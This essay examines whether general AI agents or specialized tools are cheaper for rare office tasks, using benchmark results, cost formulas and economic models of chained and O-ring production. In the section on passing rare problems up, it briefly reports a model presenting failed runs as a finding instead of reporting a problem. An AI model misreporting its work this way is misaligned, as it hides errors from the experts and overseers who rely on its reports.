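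Newer models did better than older ones by roughly the same amount at every task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50 to 65 percent. Across 22 job families, the average success rate for all models ranged from 47 percent in law to 73 percent in installation and repair. The study covers only the text-based parts of those jobs. The results look more like broad improvement than a series of separate breakthroughs.

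However, models could improve evenly on short and long tasks and still lag on unusual ones, because a task's length doesn't show how often it comes up. The researchers used only assignments that workers considered realistic and representative, which makes sense for studying typical work but excludes the odd cases. They could test the effect of frequency more directly by adding O*NET's frequency ratings to their equation. This would show whether models do worse on less frequent tasks, at least among the 20 or so that O*NET lists for each occupation.

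The results also depend on how good the work has to be. The fitted curves imply that, for a 100-minute task, 62 percent of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50 percent were at least average and 27 percent were superior. The leading models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours when answers had to be minimally sufficient, but on tasks of only nine minutes when answers had to be average. The assignments were also self-contained, so the models never had to open a finance system or ask a colleague.

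These levels are out of date, since the newest models in the study are from 2025. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 is more recent and shows how widely one release can improve performance.

| Type of work (test) | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 74.6% |
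| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Controlling simulated robots (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 64.9% |

The new version did better on every test the table reports for both versions, though the gains varied widely in size. These results are consistent with a broad rise in ability, but they can't show what caused it. Anthropic chose the tests, and it may have trained the model separately for several of these kinds of work, as Patel suspects AI companies generally do.

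Performance also remains uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds that it falls well behind people on parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. They are presumably also harder for a clerk to notice in a job the clerk has never done.

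Some testers deliberately avoid the long tail of rare tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect leading models to matter most, including chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, because AI's impact is so concentrated. They also say many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. If developers set their priorities the same way, rare office work will improve only as a by-product of training for more valuable work.

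### Contests in a single domain

A general model can outperform a specialized one in the latter's own field. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, on a mixture of financial documents and general text. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 soon did better on several finance tests. In this case, Bloomberg's exclusive data did not make up for a smaller training effort. Both models are now outdated, however, and an agent that handles varied work acceptably might still be worse at each job than a system built for it.

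More recent scores by profession don't include specialized systems for comparison. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, models of all sizes and ages produced acceptable work on 66 percent of assignments for health practitioners, 57 percent in business and finance, and 47 percent in law. The legal figure comes from only 250 ratings. A hospital choosing between a general model and a medical product would need to test both on the same assignments.

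*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on a chip design problem, in which they had to arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a specialized chip. The score is the energy used multiplied by the time taken, so lower is better. DOSA, a search method that engineers designed for this kind of problem, averaged 80.2 over the network's 24 layers. A general agent running on Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small language model, averaged 43.1.

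The general agent clearly won, but DOSA dates from 2023 and the agent's language model is years newer. Part of the gap may therefore come from the systems' ages rather than their approaches. A specialized method from 2026 might do much better than DOSA.

Specialized systems have had their greatest successes in a few very demanding fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold, designed specifically to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, greatly improved the accuracy of those predictions. Chess engines are far stronger than any human player. Weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of global records, produce forecasts that rival those of physics simulations.

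| Task | Who uses it | How developers score a result | Where the data comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Biologists everywhere | Comparison with shapes measured in laboratories | Decades of laboratory measurements |
| Weather | Nearly everyone, every day | Comparison with the weather that follows | Decades of global weather records |
| Chess | Millions of players | Wins and losses | Games the engine plays against itself |

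All three have many users to repay the investment, a clear objective, and plenty of suitable data. The patent estate has none of these. The chip contest suggests that a clear objective is not enough to keep a specialized system ahead, because a general agent can also use one to try a design, measure the result and try again.

The evidence also compares specialized systems with general agents only indirectly. AlphaFold earned its reputation against other methods of predicting protein structures, weather models against simulations, and chess engines against people and other engines. General models are moving into related work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent on a 24-hour test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. The model may have run specialized software during the test, and the score does not separate that software's contribution from the model's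 own.

### The argument that focus wins

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think that these successes follow from a general principle. The group includes Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI. They offer examples and theory rather than new experiments, and their reasoning has four main parts:

1. Computing, energy and model capacity are finite. A system that spends them all on one task should beat an equally well-funded system that divides them among many.
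2. According to a mathematical result known as the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well on some problems because its assumptions suit them.
3. Training on several tasks can make a model worse at each of them if the tasks compete for capacity or pull the model in different directions. Researchers call this negative transfer.
4. Many large models already send each input to a specialized subset of their internal parts. Goldfeder and his coauthors see this as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work.

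They conclude that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry probably won't do either task as well as a specialist.

The theorem does little to settle the question because it applies across all possible problems, including ones with no learnable pattern. Office jobs are a tiny, closely related subset of those problems, since nearly all of them involve reading, arithmetic, rules and forms. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

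The point about finite resources is stronger, but it assumes that the specialist and the generalist have similar budgets. Suppose a developer spends B on a general model that has to do m tasks. A share s of the money improves the model at everything, and the developer divides the rest equally among the tasks. Each task then benefits from

B × (s + (1 − s)/m).

If a general model has a budget of $1 billion for 10,000 tasks and none of the spending is shared, each task benefits from only $100,000. The $150,000 specialized tool from the earlier example should then perform better, if a dollar buys the same quality in both systems. If 1 percent of the spending helps with every task, each task benefits from about $10 million, and the general model should easily outperform the tool. A specialized tool with a $50 million budget would still outperform the general model, but not if 10 percent of the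 spending were shared.

Negative transfer would lower the benefit to each task, but the broad gains that Mertens and colleagues found suggest that much of what developers spend does help across text-based work. The calculation also explains why a specialist can lead in protein structure without leading in foreign pensions. Protein structure attracts enough money and data to support a very good specialist. For a job that comes up once a year, the specialist's budget might be a few hundred dollars, so the general model would have almost no competition.

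It is also hard to define a specialized system. If a large model routes pension questions to one set of internal parts and chart-making to another, it is specialized in an engineering sense. But its developer still trains, sells and connects it as one product, so the customer spreads the cost across many jobs. The long-tail argument requires only this commercial kind of generality, so it is fully compatible with the fourth point.

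Goldfeder and colleagues also propose a system that can learn, rather than only fixed, narrow tools. It should be able to learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. Progress would be measured by how fast it learns new skills. An office with 200 odd jobs needs this ability. The remaining disagreement is over whether one model can have it. Goldfeder and colleagues expect it to take a variety of models and ways of combining them.

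They also accept AI's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of more computing tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They think developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The chip contest fits the first claim better than the second, since DOSA concentrated on chips and lost.

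### An artificial market for agents

The chip contest was part of a larger experiment in which Qi and colleagues let AI agents compete in a small economy. Every agent runs on the same language model, and what distinguishes one from another is its written instructions and the tools it may use. Each has a condition for when to offer its services, a fixed bid and a balance of money. The economy works as follows:

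1. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction.
2. The highest bidder performs the step and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it.
3. The agent that performs the final step collects a reward if the result is good.
4. All agents pay rent at regular intervals, and those that run out of money disappear.
5. The system creates new agents by revising the instructions of rich agents or by correcting those of failed ones.

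Suppose a web-search agent bids 3 to act and finds a useful page, and another agent then bids 5 to take over. The search agent paid 3 and received 5, so it profits from making the next step more valuable. These payments pass the final reward back along the chain without a central manager judging who contributed what.

In the financial research test, agents answered questions about companies using four tools for searching, reading and retrieving documents. Each ordinary agent in the group could use only one tool. After 30 practice tasks, the group answered 60 percent of 20 test questions correctly. A single agent with the same language model and all four tools answered 45 percent correctly.

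The researchers then added an agent with every tool to the market alongside the specialists, to see whether it would take over. The number of copies of this agent grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks but soon fell back to one. Agents that specialized in searching company filings or the web grew to roughly five to eight copies.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the instructions evolved. The filings specialist learned to avoid a few specific mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year or confusing one division's figures with the whole company's. The generalist accumulated broad advice about breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping definitions consistent. This advice made it more careful, but it was seldom the best choice for the next step.

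The result lends some support to focus, but it is weak evidence about real markets. All the agents share one language model, and the researchers didn't train any of them separately, so a "specialist" here costs almost nothing to create. The test therefore leaves out the fixed cost that makes specialized tools uneconomic for rare work. The specialists also work together as one system that does the whole job. To a customer, a team that shares a foundation model and answers all kinds of financial questions would look much like one general product.

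The samples are also small. On 20 questions, the gap between 45 and 60 percent is three questions. Over repeated runs of the finance experiment, the full system averaged 52.5 percent. In mathematics, the group's best run scored 57.0 percent against 51.9 percent for a single unrestricted agent, but the group averaged only 43.9 percent.

The rules of this economy even contain a version of the long-tail problem. If an agent wins work on a share p of tasks, makes an average profit of g each time and pays rent of ρ per task, it can survive in the long run only if

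p > ρ / g.

This has the same form as the break-even volume for a specialized tool, with rent in place of fixed cost. An agent that specialized in a rare job would go bankrupt before the job came up again. The financial questions all drew on similar skills, so the specialists had regular work. A stream of unrelated rare jobs might have favored the generalist, and the same market could be used to test this.

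### Making the comparison fair

The chip contest shows why the age of the systems matters. Even a single release can make a large difference, as when the score on freelance projects more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A specialized product that still runs on an older model could lose to a newer general one for that reason alone, and a tester might wrongly blame its specialization.

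A fair comparison also requires both systems to do the same tasks. In Anthropic's table, Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3 percent on a cybersecurity test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61 percent. But according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

Testers also need to account for access to data. If a legal product can search a paid library of court decisions and the general agent can't, the test mostly measures the value of the library. If the customer could connect the library to either system, the tester should give it to both. If only the vendor has it, the tester can compare the systems first as sold and then with equal access. The customer can use the first comparison to decide what to buy, and the second to see whether the advantage comes from the system or the data.

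Finally, the comparison should count the cost of getting an acceptable result, including the attempts that fail. Suppose an office tries the agent first and has a person redo any job that fails the check. If a is the cost of running the agent, v the cost of checking, p the share of results that pass and w the cost of having a person do the job, the average cost is

a + v + (1 − p) × w.

Trying the agent saves money only if a + v is less than p × w. For a $200 freelance project, at Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3 percent, running the agent and checking its work must cost less than $82.60 in total. At Manus's 2.5 percent, the limit was $5. The human judges took about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished work. A client without that comparison would probably need longer.

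The *Remote Labor Index* measures savings with "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest producer of an acceptable result. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of discovering that they failed. If an office has ten $200 projects and an agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds on four, autoflation is 38 percent, because the office pays $40 for those four and $1,200 for the other six. If the office also has to pay for the six failed attempts and spend $30 checking each of the ten, it saves only 20 percent.

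The same method can reverse the result of a comparison between a general agent and a specialized tool. The illustrative figures below are for a job that costs $120 when a person does it.

| | General agent | Specialized tool |
|---|---|---|
| Results that pass the check | 60% | 90% |
| Running cost per job | $10 | $1 |
| Checking cost per job | $30 | $15 |
| Average cost of redoing failures | $48 | $12 |
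| Total cost per job before set-up | $88 | $28 |
| Set-up cost per year | $200 | $60,000 |

The tool produces much better work and costs $60 less per job to run, but the office would need about 1,000 jobs a year to recover its extra set-up cost. At 50 jobs a year, the agent would cost $92 per job and the tool $1,228, including set-up. For rare work, the lower-quality system can still be the better purchase if its results pass often enough to beat having a person do the job.

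A group of universities could test a general agent on 200 closed cases from their files, each of a kind that none of them sees more than once a year. The agent would get only the records and contacts that the clerk who handled the case had at the start. A reviewer who knows how the case turned out would then grade both results without knowing which was the clerk's. With 200 cases, the sampling error would be at most about seven percentage points in either direction.

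## Allowing for the links between tasks

Each of those closed cases is a sequence of tasks, from the first letter to the last payment. Most tasks come in such sequences, where passing work from one step to the next takes time and a mistake in one step can make the rest worthless. The cost comparisons so far priced each task type separately, as if an office could automate one without affecting the others. Allowing for the links between tasks changes which system is cheapest, and not always in the general agent's favor.

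### Checking only the end of a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models production as an ordered series of steps. Its main example is a data scientist's job with five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist does the first and last. AI does the three in the middle, feeding the data into the analysis and the analysis into the report, and the data scientist checks only the report. The researchers call such a run of AI steps an AI chain.

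Suppose each attempt takes the person t minutes of instructing and checking, and let q₂, q₃ and q₄ be the chances that the AI gets each middle step right. If the person repeats the request until the report is right, the expected time is

t / (q₂ × q₃ × q₄).

A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no additional check. The figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Person alone | Instructing and checking AI, per attempt | Chance AI gets it right |
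|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the data | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 95% |
| Building the analysis | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 90% |
| Drafting the report | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 90% |

Considered on its own, finding the data is a job for the data scientist, because it takes 15 minutes by hand and 20 / 0.95, or 21, with AI. Now suppose AI does the analysis and the report as one chain, which takes 30 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 37 minutes, of the data scientist's time. Finding the data by hand adds 15 minutes, for a total of 52, while having AI find it as part of the chain adds only 2, for a total of 39. AI should therefore find the data, even though the data scientist is faster at that step alone, as long as AI finds the right data more than 71 percent of the time.

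The model assumes that checking the report takes equally long however many earlier steps AI has done, and that the checker catches every failure. Both assumptions are generous. A reviewer may miss that a report uses last year's salary data, because the report can still read well. If the reviewer needs 40 minutes instead of 30 because nobody has looked at the data, the saving disappears. Rare work, which is often slower to check, is especially likely to need the extra time.

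The order of the steps also affects how long a job takes. In another of the paper's examples, each step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 unit to manage with AI. The AI always succeeds at half the steps but only one time in ten at the other half. A ten-step job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, because every easy step needs its own check. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 units.

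Chaining also makes the gains from better AI uneven. The researchers describe a process with a short, skilled step that is hard for AI and a long, simple step that is easy for it. As their measure of AI quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, labor costs fall from 18 to about 12.5. Beyond that point, it is cheaper to chain both steps and have a less skilled worker check the result, and labor costs drop to about 4.2 at a quality of 0.9. Linked work may therefore change little through years of improvement in AI and then shift to AI quickly.

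### Whether real work shows this pattern

To test the model, the researchers had to know which tasks AI does and in what order people do them. They took the tasks of 872 US occupations from O*NET and counted a task as done by AI if it appeared in Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. GPT-5-mini then put each occupation's tasks into a sensible order. They found three patterns that fit the model:

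- Tasks done by AI tend to sit next to each other. The average unbroken run is 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than in 1,000 versions of the data with the tasks in random order.
- Occupations use AI less if the tasks that suit it are scattered. The researchers measure scatter by assuming that AI does every suitable task, merging neighboring ones into single blocks, and dividing the number of blocks and leftover tasks by the original number of tasks. An increase of 0.1 in this measure goes with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done by AI, among occupations with equal shares of suitable tasks.
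- A task is more likely to be done by AI if the task just before or after it is. The difference is about 12 percentage points at first. It shrinks to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within one family of occupations or one kind of activity, and tasks two places away then make no clear difference.

History teachers, sales engineers and firefighting supervisors each have 25 tasks on the list, and in each occupation 32 percent of the tasks suit AI. But AI does more of the work in the occupations where the suitable tasks cluster more closely.

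The evidence is suggestive, and the researchers do not claim it shows cause and effect. The effect of scatter is clear only under a broad definition of suitable tasks, which includes those where a language model needs extra software. The order of the tasks is also a language model's guess, although the results held when the researchers asked it in ten other ways.

The data are more informative about clustering than about unchecked chains. The average run is 1.45 tasks long, so at least 55 percent of runs contain a single task. Even when two neighboring tasks both appear in the Claude data, a person may have read the output of one before starting the next.

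### One agent or several tools

The model has only one AI technology, so it doesn't compare a general agent with a set of specialized tools. Its treatment of hand-offs between people suggests how the two would compare. In a three-task example, three specialized workers would cost 9 units if hand-offs were free. Hand-offs raise the cost to 18.5, so giving the first two tasks to one better-paid worker with broader skills is slightly cheaper, at 18.

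Specialized tools have the same difficulty if a person has to check each tool's output and enter it into the next. Suppose a job has five steps and a general agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The agent then completes the whole job correctly 59 percent of the time. If a person spends 20 minutes instructing and checking the agent on each attempt, the job takes 34 minutes of their time on average. Five tools that are each right 99 percent of the time would take less of the person's time only if they spent less than about 6.7 minutes on each tool. If the agent's success rate per step rose to 97 percent, that limit would fall to 4.6 minutes.

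An office can avoid these hand-offs by paying programmers to connect the tools. But each connection is another fixed cost, worth paying only for a sequence of tasks that recurs often. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and an office whose odd jobs each use the tools in a different order would need to connect many of those pairs but would rarely use most of the connections.

This strengthens the long-tail argument, because a sequence can be rare even if every step in it is common, as may be true of van der Aalst's purchase orders. A vendor could pool demand across thousands of firms and sell an excellent tool for each step, but every firm would still have to join the steps. A general agent that can carry work from one step to the next saves that expense, provided its errors don't accumulate.

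### When one weak step spoils the product

In 1986 a faulty seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle's other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993. In O-ring production, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If one task has a quality of zero, the output is zero, however good the others are.

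Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. As aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains, a worker with h hours and n equally important tasks spends h/n hours on each. Each task then has quality a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, the worker can spread the same hours over the remaining n − k tasks, and output becomes

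θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k).

Suppose the worker has eight hours, four tasks and a productivity of 0.3. Two hours on each task give a quality of 0.6, so output is 0.6⁴, or 0.13. Then a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.5. The worker spends two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, raising their quality to 0.8, and output nearly doubles to 0.5 × 0.8³, or 0.26. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In this example, automation raises output as long as the machine's quality is above 0.25, which is less than half the worker's original 0.6.

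A mediocre general agent could therefore be useful on rare tasks just by freeing workers' time for other tasks. This works only if the extra time improves those other tasks. A clerk who already does payroll correctly, for example, can't do it much better with an extra hour.

Links between tasks also make a worker's last remaining task unusually valuable to automate. In an example from aleximas, a firm can spend $10 million to automate one task. It has far more reason to do so if that is the worker's only remaining task than if 19 others remain, because only then can it stop paying the worker. Rare tasks may well be the last to be automated. Suppose an office pays a clerk $60,000 a year for odd jobs that take 120 hours. At $30 an hour, those jobs are worth $3,600, but automating all of them could save the full $60,000. This favors an agent that can do all the remaining jobs over a tool that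 can do only one. The saving is smaller if the office can hire the clerk for fewer hours or give the clerk other work.

The same multiplication raises the value of a specialized tool at the weakest step. Suppose a five-step job is worth $1,000 if done perfectly, and a specialized tool would raise the quality of one step from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Quality of the other four steps | Gain per job from the specialized tool | Jobs a year needed to repay $60,000 |
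|---|---|---|
| 0.6 each | $52 | 1,157 |
| 0.95 each | $326 | 184 |

As general agents get better at the other four steps, the specialized tool's advantage on the fifth becomes worth more, so the tool breaks even at a lower volume of jobs. Better general agents could therefore create a market for some specialized tools. But at a handful of jobs a year, this tool still would not pay for itself.

Because the return on automating one task depends on the others, firms may automate several at once. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, expects some firms to adopt a package of tools instead of adding them one by one. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result by considering how workers learn. Doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could take over. For instance, a clerk might keep processing ordinary pensions to understand the unusual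 ones. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks therefore adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more.

### What the remaining tasks do to growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a milder version of this idea to the whole US economy. In their model, extra output from one task can partly make up for a shortage of another, but never completely. They call the tasks that hold back the total "weak links". A formula in lecture slides by Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the gain from their model if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. Output is multiplied by

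(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is those tasks' share of costs and σ measures how easily other tasks can substitute for them. If σ is 1/2, the formula is simply 1 / (1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent.

The formula puts a ceiling on how much automating frequent tasks can raise output, and any further growth has to come from the long tail. If frequent tasks make up 80 percent of costs, automating all of them perfectly multiplies output by five. If they make up only 44 percent, as in the heavier of the imaginary tails considered earlier, it multiplies output by 1.8.

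Jones and Tonetti project that automation will speed up growth, but that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher by 2060. If people always have to do a small set of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people become more productive. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks have been automated. They also fitted the model to past decades, so the projections could be far too low if AI breaks with the historical pattern.

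Even full automation could take a long time to finish. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks as a power of time. If that power were −1, each halving of the share would take twice as long as the one before.

None of this shows that the weak links are rare tasks rather than frequent ones that machines do badly, such as nursing or cleaning. A rare task holds back output only if other work has to wait for it. A university can keep teaching while the dead professor's royalties remain unsettled, but a payroll fault that nobody has seen before can stop everyone's pay.

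### Passing rare problems up

Office workers already deal with unusual problems by asking someone who knows more. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modeled firms as hierarchies of knowledge, in which workers handle common problems and pass the exceptions up to experts, who then spend no time on routine work. If workers get stuck on 10 percent of problems, and an expert takes a fifth as long to answer a question as a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support 1 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50, workers.

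*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to this model. The agents all have the same level of knowledge, and firms can run as many as their computing power allows. Which roles the agents take depends on how much they know and whether they can work alone.

| Type of AI | Its place in the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as today's workers | At the bottom, with human experts handling exceptions |
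| Works alone, knows as much as today's experts | At the top in some firms, advising people who know less; at the bottom in others, doing routine work for people who know more |
| Can only give advice | At the top |

So the model predicts that agents will work at the bottom of some firms, at the top of some firms, or both, but never in both layers of the same firm. The reason, according to Autor's slides, is that an AI expert would know nothing its AI workers didn't already know.

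Ide and Talamàs don't distinguish general agents from specialized tools, and their model has no fixed cost for each kind of problem. With that cost added, specialized tools can compete for work at the bottom because it is frequent. A general agent would face little competition from them at the top, because the exceptions that get there are individually rare. The long-tail argument therefore favors general agents mainly at the top. But an agent has to know as much as the experts to work there. Until it does, it competes with specialized tools at the bottom while people still handle the rare problems.

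The model also ranks problems by difficulty, not rarity, and some rare jobs are easy. An agent with modest knowledge could do many of them without reaching the top of any hierarchy. A tool could handle all the common cases without matching the general agent's knowledge, so a firm could reasonably put the tool in the lower layer and the agent in the upper one. The model rules out AI in both layers only because it assumes that every AI knows the same things.

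Passing problems up to an expert works only if workers notice when they are stuck. Workers in the model always notice, but in Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra presented failed runs as a finding instead of reporting a problem. An agent that does this with a pension case passes a wrong answer on to the next step without an expert seeing it.

Experts may also lose skill if agents take over the common work. Autor describes a study at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found such a growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterward. Autor warns that the study had no comparison group and no independent count of the growths. If the effect is real, people who handle only exceptions may gradually get worse at them. Autor also calls the hierarchy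 model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive".

### Checking a workflow

These links are specific enough to check in a single piece of work, such as the dead professor's royalties. The figures in this example are invented and add up to the clerk's four hours.

1. Map the steps in order, with the time each one takes and which steps have to wait for others. Here the clerk finds the patent agreement (60 minutes), establishes who the heirs are (90), calculates their shares (30), sets up the payments (30) and writes to the heirs (30).
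2. Count the hand-offs under each possible arrangement. A hand-off is any point where a person has to check the work or move it to another person or system.
3. Find the bottleneck by estimating how often the agent would get each step right and multiplying the results. Suppose the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time on every step except establishing the heirs, where complicated family documents reduce its success rate to 20 percent.

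Suppose also that instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes per attempt if the agent only finds the agreement, and 40 minutes if it does a chain of tasks that ends with the letters.

| Arrangement | Clerk's time |
|---|---|
| Clerk does everything | 240 minutes |
| Agent does all five steps | 246 minutes |
| Agent finds the agreement, clerk establishes the heirs, agent does the rest | 158 minutes |
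| Clerk establishes the heirs first, agent does the other four steps in one chain | 139 minutes |

The agent is good at four of the five steps, but using it for all five saves no time. The real result would probably be worse, because the formula treats attempts as independent, while an agent that misreads a will once may well misread it again. Putting the difficult step first saves 19 minutes, because the other four then need only one check.

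For a workflow that runs often, the map should include the exceptions and the hours they take. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. In the personnel office, the few unusual cases took more hours than all the salary changes combined.

The map also shows what a specialist would be worth. If a legal service could establish the heirs with only 30 minutes of the clerk's time, the royalties would take 79 minutes instead of 139, saving an hour. At $30 an hour, the service would be worth up to $30 per case to the office.

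## Allowing for agents that write, use and become specialized tools

In the royalties example, a specialized legal service could do the one step that the agent does badly. General agents and specialized tools can overlap much more than that. An agent can write a program to do a job, or follow instructions stored for that job. Developers can also use a large general model to train a small one for a single kind of work. Each arrangement changes the volumes at which a tool, an agent or a person is cheapest.

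### When an agent writes the tool

In the earlier three-way comparison, the specialized tool overtook the agent only at about 5,400 instances a year, because of its fixed cost of $60,000 a year. Suppose coding agents cut that to $3,000 and the other costs stay the same. The tool is then cheaper when

3,000 + n < 200 + 12n,

or when n is above 2,800 / 11, about 255.

With a Zipf exponent of 1, this lowers the agent's share of all instances from about 51 to 26 percent and raises the tools' share from 46 to 72 percent. The agent's share falls from 82 to 50 percent with an exponent of 0.8, and from 24 to 9 percent with an exponent of 1.2. Better general agents can therefore reduce the work that general agents do directly. Someone still needs a general agent to write the tools, but pays for it once per tool instead of on every instance.

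*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three recurring requests in a simulated set of everyday apps. One was to move a wake-up alarm and switch off the others, and another was to remove songs released before a certain year from a music library. An agent did each kind of request 14 to 17 times. A second agent then read the records of those runs and wrote a program, testing it along the way. The program calls a model only when it has to choose from a list, such as which kind of alarm the user means.

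The programs handled all 30 new test cases correctly, while the original agent handled 29. A typical run took 0.6 seconds instead of 46 and cost 98 times less. If C is the cost of the recorded runs and of writing the program, a the agent's cost per run and r the program's, the program pays for itself after

C / (a − r)

runs. For the three requests, that came to 31, 41 and 50 runs.

These figures cover only computing costs, and C was between 6 and 13 cents. The programs saved less than half a cent per run, so if a clerk paid $30 an hour spent an hour checking one, the office would need more than 7,000 extra runs to recover the cost. Most of a program's benefit to an office would have to come from no longer checking every result.

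The number of past cases also matters. When the second agent saw only one recorded run, its alarm program passed four of ten tests and its song program passed two, because it had mistaken details of that one case for the general procedure. With three runs, both programs passed all ten. An office that has handled only one patent estate could give an agent only one example. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the programs had to handle new data but every request had already appeared in at least one recorded run.

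Some frequent work can't be done well by a program alone. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested programs on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of different layouts. A program that relied on fixed text patterns got 20 percent of the key fields right, compared with 80 percent for a model that read each invoice. A mixed version used a program to run the process and a model only to read the fields. It also reached 80 percent and typically took less than half as long. On a simpler task with clean inputs, a pure program saved as many tokens in about 17 uses as it took to write. Several of the researchers work for the company XY.AI Labs, so they may have a commercial interest in the method.

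*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar approach at Microsoft, in a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. After at least ten successful runs in which the agent nearly always takes the same steps, the system locks in those steps and calls a model only for interpretation. After 50 more successful runs and a human review, a program can take over completely.

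Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45 percent. Another 30 percent used the halfway version, and agents still handled the remaining 25 percent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents doubled. Malik works at Microsoft, and because there was no control group, other changes may have contributed to the savings. He expects smaller benefits where most incidents happen only once, as they do at the far end of the long tail.

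### Keeping the tool working

The $3,000 in the running example assumes that coding agents make repairs cheaper too. Half of the original $60,000 paid for upkeep. If B is the cost of building the tool, L its life in years, k the number of repairs a year and M the cost of each repair, the yearly fixed cost is

F = B/L + k × M.

The original tool's upkeep costs the same as one $30,000 repair a year. The table shows what happens if agents cut some or all of these costs by 95 percent, again with a Zipf exponent of 1.

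| What coding agents change | Yearly fixed cost | Instances a year at which the tool overtakes the agent | Agent's share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | 5,436 | 51% |
| Building is cheaper, repairs are not | $31,500 | 2,845 | 46% |
| Both are cheaper, but the tool needs monthly repairs | $19,500 | 1,755 | 42% |
| Both are cheaper, with one repair a year | $3,000 | 255 | 26% |

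Cheap code alone therefore changes little. The large shift toward tools happens only if repairs are both cheap and infrequent.

One of Microsoft's programs broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system switched back to a version that used a model, which could read the new format, and went back to the program after a series of successful runs. A general agent that can take over like this lets work continue while someone repairs the tool.

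Agents are less reliable when they modify their own code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 software projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier code. It succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often on its own code. Earlier mistakes caused most of this gap, since two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from an earlier step. The gap disappeared when the earlier code passed all those tests and did not already include the next change.

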